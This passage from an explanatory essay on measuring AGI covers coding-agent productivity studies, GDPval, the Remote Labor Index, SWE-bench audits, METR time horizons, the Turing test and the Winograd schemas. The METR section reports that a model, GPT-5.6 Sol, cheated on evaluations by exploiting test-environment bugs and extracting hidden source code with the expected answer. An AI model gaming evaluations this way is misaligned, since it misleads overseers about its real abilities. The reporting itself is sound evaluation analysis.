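Microsoft and OpenAI eventually agreed on payments without settling what AGI is, and employers can likewise buy an AI system if its work is worth more than it costs, whatever abilities it lacks. Many software companies have bought *coding agents*, language models that read a company's code, change it, run it and correct the results. These agents have greatly increased how much code developers produce. None has a published score that would make it AGI under the main cognitive definitions. GPT-5, the latest model with an official score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, scored only 57%.

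### More code, and somewhat more software

The simplest measure of a coding agent's effect is the share of code that AI writes. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. AI companies report similar shares for their own code, but they also sell the tools. Even an accurate share doesn't measure how much extra software AI has produced, because developers might have written the same functions by hand.

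He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the extra output at one mid-sized software company by following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before someone merges them. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

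Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer starts using an agent and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rose by 40%, but the estimated effect of AI is only about 17%, because 1.4 divided by 1.2 is about 1.17. The main estimate was that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

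The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The average effect over all months after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one method's result could have been due to chance. Conditions at the company also favoured AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In code repositories that predated 2022, the estimated gain was 12%, which could also have been due to chance.

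When managers set a target, staff may hit it without doing more useful work, for example by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total. None of these checks measures the value of the extra code.

The target also came to measure something slightly different, because people reviewed a smaller share of merged pull requests. In early 2025, 89% received at least one human review. By April 2026 only 68% did, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer had fallen from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered most of the pull requests that no person reviewed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that figure would not show slower damage, such as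 code that nobody fully understands.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later steps between writing code and delivering it to customers. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are estimates of how much output rose among developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

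| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Someone who counts commits would therefore report a gain of 180%, and someone who counts releases a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links. Each stage needs human work as well as the output of the previous stage, and extra code can't replace much of that work. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, which is low. If code and human review count equally at one stage, that elasticity gives

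Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, C is code and H is human review, all compared with their earlier levels. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would move the limit, but there would still be one. The limit would rise if AI could also do the reviewing, as He and colleagues' company has begun to let it do.

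Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

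### When an effect counts as transformative

Results like these matter for a definition that ignores mental abilities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. A collection of narrow programs could meet this definition, but a system with every ability of an educated adult would not if it were too expensive to use.

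"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is as vague a threshold as "human-level". It could refer to the growth rate in the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, when output per person probably grew by less than 1% a year. That would be an ordinary or even disappointing rate in a rich country today, so the threshold would be low. It would be very high if the phrase referred to the difference between life in 1750 and life in 1900, and it might take generations to know whether AI had met it.

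People who want an earlier answer have to measure something else. The next table uses invented cut-offs, but its evidence comes from the three coding studies.

| What is counted | Possible cut-off | Do coding agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | A tenfold rise within a year | Yes at He and colleagues' company, where spending on one tool rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months |
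| Tasks automated | Most code changes | Yes at that company, which labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written; no for new Python functions in the US, on the 2025 estimate of 29% |
| Finished output | Twice as many releases | No, the estimated gain is 30% |
| Use of the output | Any rise in total use of new apps | No, in any of the four marketplaces |
| The whole economy | A change comparable to the industrial revolution | No, nothing measured so far is on that scale |

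Coding agents meet the cut-offs for what goes into software but not those for what comes out. Revenue belongs with the inputs, because whatever a company spends on an agent is revenue for the seller, even if the code turns out to be useless. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, which adds to Anthropic's revenue but is little evidence of what a pull request is worth. Fast-growing revenue is still some evidence of value, because customers tend to eventually stop paying for a product that gives them nothing.

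Output has the opposite weakness, because it responds late. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their rules and habits as well as buy the machines. By the time AI appears clearly in national output, it may have been able to do the work for a long time. On this view, the best early evidence comes from giving AI systems paid work and seeing how well they do it.

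### Near parity or almost no automation

Two groups tested AI on paid work in autumn 2025 and got very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model's work was approaching the quality of industry experts' work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI agent could complete one project in forty. The second team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Its senior members included Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the psychometric definition of AGI.

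| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experienced professionals based on their own work, in 44 mostly digital occupations | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers, in 23 categories |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with expert grading for 220 | 240 projects, with 230 kept private for scoring |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
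| What counts as success | An expert ranks the AI's work above the human's or level with it | An evaluator finds the AI's work at least as good as the human's and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then chose the mostly digital occupations that account for the most pay in each. Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index by advertising for freelancers on the platform Upwork and buying examples of their past work, so it includes a lot of game development, architecture, product design, and video and audio production. They say earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. They also left out back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because evaluators could not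 easily judge it on a web page. The index therefore lacks some of the work that coding agents do best.

The two tests also measure success differently. GDPval's graders rank unlabelled pieces of work, so an AI's flawed report can win if the human's is worse. The Remote Labor Index compares the AI's work with a professional's finished project, and the AI's version has to be good enough for a client to accept. A set of house plans with eleven good drawings and a serious error in the staircase would probably fail.

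Longer projects make this stricter standard harder to meet. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be right, and an AI agent gets each part right 70% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes 0.7¹⁰ of such projects, or slightly less than 3%, even though it could look nearly as good as a professional on single tasks. If it improved to 90% on each part, it would complete 35% of projects. A modest improvement can therefore raise a very low automation rate quickly, so a low rate is poor evidence that automation is far off.

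The example shows only that both results could be right about the same system. It doesn't show how much the length of the projects, the kind of work and the grading each contribute to the gap. Finding out would require varying one of these at a time, for instance by grading GDPval's tasks on whether a client would accept the work.

GDPval's 47.6% is the share of comparisons with professionals' work that the model won or tied, not the share of jobs, or of the work in these occupations, that AI could do. Because ties count as successes, parity is above 50%. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 55% of the time. Graders also disagreed with one another in 29% of cases. The result is somewhat more credible because OpenAI built the test and a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came top.

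Both tests leave out much of what an employee does. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary background, while employees often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse when they received less context. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client. An AI system that scored 100% on both tests could still be unable to hold a job, although it would almost certainly change what employers hire people to do. Both sets of results describe models from 2025, so neither percentage shows what current systems can do. The gap between the percentages is still informative because the two teams tested models of the same generation.

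### SWE-bench and its replacement

Human graders are slow and expensive. Comparing two pieces of work for GDPval took more than an hour on average. Testers can often check software automatically by running it. *SWE-bench*, which appeared in 2023, does this with real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. It passes if its fix satisfies tests it has not seen, some for the fault itself and others to check that the rest of the program still works.

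Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced engineers check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. It released these as *SWE-bench Verified* in August 2024, and AI companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major launch. In early 2025 the leading models solved between 40% and 52% of the problems. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures reflected the limits of the models or faults in the benchmark.

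OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail by choosing another name.

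OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that models often failed. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been confident that only 5–10% were flawed. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score that skill alone could be expected to earn.

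A model that had seen the answers could still score higher. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task description did not specify it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

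The best score on the replacement benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. Investigators using AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

The top score, 80.3%, is higher than these counts would suggest. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. But the engineers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and by their count models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of it. For the others, models may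 have guessed what the tests required or seen the solution before. Either way, part of the increase from 23.3% does not measure ability to do the task as written.

A score can also mislead for reasons other than faulty tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a check on fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects whether they would accept 296 fixes written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed some human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing which fixes were human. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed. Some had poor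 style, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The finding does mean that someone who read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real software problems" would have overestimated how much finished work the model could supply without further help.

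SWE-bench Verified therefore had errors in both directions. Unfair tests made models look worse than they were, while familiar problems and a low standard of acceptance made them look better. These errors may not cancel out, and their balance shifts as models improve. If a tenth of the problems are faulty, they hardly affect the ranking of the best models when those models solve half the benchmark, but once the models solve four fifths, faulty problems make up much of the remainder that could distinguish them.

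### How long a task AI can do

Even a perfect benchmark eventually saturates if its scores stop at 100%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a scale without a fixed maximum. It defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task the system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs rather than the time the AI takes. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

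METR tests each AI agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it pays professionals to do the same work and takes an average of the successful times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the chance is one half.

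The same curve gives a much shorter horizon for anyone who needs more reliable work. If a system has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours and its 99% horizon is 6 minutes. If β is 2, they are 5 hours and 1 hour. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task they can complete reliably. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, because measuring it accurately would require many more very short tasks. The 99% horizon may be the most useful of the three for jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences.

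The time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR uses skilled professionals who, like new employees, come to each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knows the code would often finish faster. If such people needed half as long for every task, using their times would cut a 10-hour horizon to 5 hours without any change in the AI. METR also warns that the horizon applies to its own kind of task, which has clear instructions and automatic scoring. It expects horizons for other paid work to vary enormously, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do a full day's work in any job.

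Even for one set of tasks, the estimates are rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. These differ somewhat from the earlier estimates but mostly fall within their ranges, which is reassuring about the method. The enlarged set still has few very long tasks, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The best systems can therefore outgrow this test too, even though the time scale has no upper limit.

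The rules had their largest effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depended on how METR treated cheating attempts, as shown below.

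| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a buyer who needs the work done within the rules. This can underestimate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the scoring, which may interest someone worried about security but is weak evidence of skill at software engineering. Excluding the cheating attempts works only if the model was equally likely to cheat on any task. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that were most informative about its limit, so excluding those attempts left little data for estimating the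 upper end of the curve.

The choice also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. If a company or regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have missed it under the first rule and met it under the other two. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions influences how often a model cheats, so the wording could affect the result too.

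METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

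## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas: passed without settling what they tested

Tests of thinking lack an obvious point of reference like the one for paid work, which a client either accepts or rejects. In the best known, the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that for decades people took passing it as a strong sign of AGI. Language models passed the standard version in 2025. By then they had also passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which its designers meant as an improvement on the Turing test. Researchers still disagree about what either result shows.

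### Turing's replacement

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly dropped it. Answering it would have required defining "machine" and "think". He reasoned that if the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

Turing proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator questions both in writing to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. He asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a judge tries to tell one person from one machine.

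Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

Turing acknowledged a strong objection, that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason, but thought it wouldn't matter if some machine could play the game well. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that gave the right answer at once would be easier to identify.

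### Whom the judges picked

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested four AI systems with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages on a split screen with a person and an AI system, both trying to seem human. After up to five minutes, the judge decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

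Three of the systems were the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for key words and answers with stock phrases. If someone mentions their father, it might ask what else comes to mind when they think of him.

The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also had the model play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops, knows little about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table shows how often judges took each system for the human.

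| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Whether a model passed depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing unless judges picked it as the human significantly less than half the time, the rate that guessing would produce. By that rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed with the persona prompt. With the minimal prompt, they passed when the judges were Prolific participants but failed when the judges were undergraduates.

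Turing's 70% was a forecast rather than a pass mark, but it implies a much lower standard. A judge who is right 70% of the time picks the machine the other 30%. Judges picked both models more than 30% of the time overall, even with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA came within three points of 30% among the Prolific participants. Turing's original question implies another standard, the rate at which a man fools the interrogator, which Jones and Bergen did not measure.

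A later test in Finland gave a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had predicted that a language model would fail in Finnish, which makes up far less of the training data than English and has a spoken form quite unlike the written one. Each of 36 participants judged OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 against another participant, with no time limit. To reduce their influence, the researchers gave the model the rules and had it write its own prompt. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

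The model passed under the rule Segersven and Henttonen had set, but there were only 36 verdicts. Excluding the undecided ones, the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about 35% to 68% of the time, so Finns may still be moderately good at spotting the model. Models have not succeeded in every test. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which judges caught older language models more than 90% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups. Some models passed for people, but the humans remained partly recognisable.

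### Intelligence, human likeness or credulous judges

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to find out whether the judges were paying attention. If the judges had been guessing, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but they picked it 23% of the time. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% either. Yet ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, so their verdicts depended on their expectations of AI as well as of people.

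Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but Jones and Bergen's judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. One of the judges' more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when the persona prompt told it to write little and not to pretend to wide knowledge. The underlying model was the same, so the improvement is hard to see as a gain in intelligence.

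Jones and Bergen reply that it matters little whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt deserve the credit, because adapting so easily to instructions is part of what makes these models flexible. That is reasonable, but it means that passing the test is evidence of skill at playing a character, which is narrower than general intelligence. They conclude that the Turing test is "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness".

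Even "humanlikeness" needs some qualification, because GPT-4.5 beat real people by coming closer to the judges' idea of how a person writes. In Finland, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't be enough for a pass, because in each game the model has to seem more human than a real person. The Finnish result weakens this argument, since style misled the judges more than anything else did.

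Finnish judges did better when they used what they knew about language models' strengths and weaknesses, though they did so in only 24 of the 178 exchanges. If this works in general, passing depends partly on how familiar the public is with current systems, so the same model could pass one year and fail the next. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the test as a check on whether a system can pass as a member of a particular group. In an earlier test they cite, a language model got rock climbers' slang and facts about climbing right but was unconvincing about fear.

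Whatever a pass on the Turing test shows about thinking, it is useful evidence that anyone running a scam by text message can now use a program that many people would take for a person.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Better judges and longer tests would remove some of these doubts, but the philosopher Ned Block argued that one would remain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour, with the machine replying as an invented Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

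Such a machine would always reply sensibly, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant until we learn how the player does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

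By Block's own rough figures, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, so the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to pass the test", an unintelligent machine that passes would be a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. Such a machine is not a contradiction, even if nobody could ever build it. Bridgman's critics found the same difficulty in defining a concept by the way people measure it.

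The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants Block the logical point but thinks a pass can still be very strong evidence. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, works out how long a conversation could be before a memorising machine ran out of storage. English text carries about one bit of information per character, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a conversation of n bits needs storage of about 2^n. Shieber estimates that the whole universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, then generously raises the limit to 10^200. Since 10^200 is about 2^664, even that memory would be full after some 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

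One conversation could go well by luck, so Shieber wants many. Suppose testers randomly sample 1,000 of all possible conversations, and a machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of the sample. Shieber calculates that the chance it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 10^27.

Shieber (2014) tightens the limit in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. A memorizing machine a mile in radius, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could handle less than six seconds of speech, or about 19 words.

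Real tests can be close to the larger of these limits. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages. If those averaged 17 words or fewer, the whole exchange stayed under 140 words, and a memory the size of the universe could in theory cover every conversation of that length. No machine that people could build would have nearly that much memory, so GPT-4.5 did not pass by looking up complete conversations.

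Shieber's argument rules out only pure memorisation. Block also describes a hybrid that combines a modest stock of prepared conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and we can infer little from the storage limit about how well that would do. Language models work differently from both, computing each reply from patterns they learned from text. Whether that process counts as thinking depends on its mechanism, and a conversation transcript provides only indirect evidence of that mechanism.

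### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that needed no judges and was harder to bluff. He proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in a 2011 paper and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a sentence pair of the kind it uses.

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. When "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The program gets one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to.

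This design defeats many simple strategies, such as choosing the nearer noun or the subject of the sentence, which give the same answer for both versions and are therefore right half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that word association can solve, such as one built on a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so a pair about their size avoids this problem. The designers called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would not help much.

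With grammar and association ruled out, answering seemed to require knowing that a large object won't fit into a small container. Other schemas seemed to require knowledge of stacking, lines of sight or gratitude. People understand such sentences without noticing the ambiguity and get about 95% right, while guessing gives 50%. Levesque and his colleagues reasoned that a program would need common sense to score as well as people, and that a program with that much common sense would probably have more.

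### From guessing to 90%

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts what happened next. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and a set of 273 sentences became the standard test. The only competition, held in 2016, used similar pronoun problems from books and articles. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score above chance on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018. Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by November the record was 90.1%.

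The successful programs were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on sentences like the schemas. The model that scored 90.1% had been further trained on *WinoGrande*, a collection of about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, nearly 41,000 of them for training. WinoGrande was also meant to be a harder test, but by 2021 the best models trained on it scored close to humans on that test too. Kocijan and colleagues complain that its schemas are often flawed and break the original rules. They also see no point in training a program on Winograd schemas, because the challenge was meant for programs that could already work out what pronouns refer to.

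Several people had warned that this might happen. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would solve this one kind of puzzle without making progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Kocijan and colleagues agree with the critics that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. Two of the review's authors, Davis and Morgenstern, were among the three people who developed the challenge, and they had once hoped that solving it would demonstrate such reasoning.

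### Cues in the wording and lenient scoring

The designers chose sentences in pairs because a program that ignores the changed word can't get both right, but testers scored the sentences one at a time. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model trained on WinoGrande a point only when it answered both sentences of a pair correctly. They also removed the two nouns from the text, which leaves something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, but nobody should be able to do this reliably.

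| Test | Sentences scored singly | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Original challenge | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original challenge, nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, nouns removed | 53.1% | 31.1% |

A stricter rule lowers any imperfect score, so the ten-point drop on the original challenge doesn't by itself show that the model was cheating. But the two percentages fit a set of 136 pairs in which the model got both sentences right in 108 and exactly one right in the other 28. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same noun both times, so in about a fifth of the pairs, changing the crucial word made no difference to the model's answer. The usual scoring still gave it 28 points for those pairs.

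The results without the nouns show that some sentences contained cues to their answers. Other researchers had already found that people could solve 37 of the 273 sentences by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. But when Elazar and colleagues left out those 37 sentences, the model still scored 89.5%, almost the same as before. Its score with the nouns removed was also well below its full score. Such cues explain part of the model's success, but probably not most of it.

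Elazar and colleagues suspected that the extra training explained much of the rest. They took models without that training, replaced "it" with the correct noun, and had the models predict whether "large" or "small" came next. Under the stricter scoring, these models did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the apparent common sense came mostly from practice on WinoGrande. Alternatively, the new format may have been harder and hidden some ability. The models tested date from around 2018 to 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

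Leaked answers are also a problem for later models. The schemas have been on the web for years, and the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, included some of them. The designers had expected a large body of English text wouldn't help a program as long as nobody had posted the answers online.

### A question set aside and a word left open

Turing deliberately replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of how often judges mistake a machine for a person. Experiments can answer the new question once someone fixes the judges, the time limit and the pass mark. People who complain that GPT-4.5 passed without thinking are returning to the question Turing declined to discuss. They are entitled to do so, because few people cared about the imitation game for its own sake.

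Levesque and his colleagues said they were testing common sense, but never said which everyday knowledge it included or how much of it a program needs. Their rules specify only what a schema must look like. Kocijan and colleagues admit that a hundred or so schemas could hardly touch all the areas of common sense that an intelligent system should have. The designers relied on inferring broader understanding from a few examples. That works for people, who rarely understand suitcases without also understanding cups and cupboards, but nobody had checked whether it works for programs. The Metaculus question relies on the challenge, so this gap affects it too.

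In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues wrote that common sense remained one of the main challenges for AI, citing nonsensical answers from language models and mistakes by speech recognition systems and robots. Those language models are long out of date, and newer ones do well on everyday questions. GPT-5 scored nearly full marks for general knowledge on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. In the Finnish Turing test, judges based 14 of their assessments on bodily or sensory experience and were right no more than half the time. Neither result tests common sense thoroughly, because the general-knowledge score covers much else and 14 assessments are very few.

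Critics of the newest models still appeal to something like common sense, as Toby Walsh did when he compared Astra with an eight-year-old. He may well be right that Astra has such gaps. But until someone lists what an eight-year-old's common sense covers, critics can keep looking for gaps and defenders can dismiss each one as unimportant.

Researchers understand the ability the schemas were meant to test a little better than they did in 2012. They now know that choosing the right noun doesn't require understanding why it is right, because models that chose correctly often couldn't pick out the correct explanation. But researchers still have no agreed list of what common sense includes. By 2022 Davis had collected 157 benchmarks for it. When Morgenstern presented the challenge at a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on it alone would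 convince them that a system was intelligent.

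## ARC-AGI: three benchmarks built from one definition

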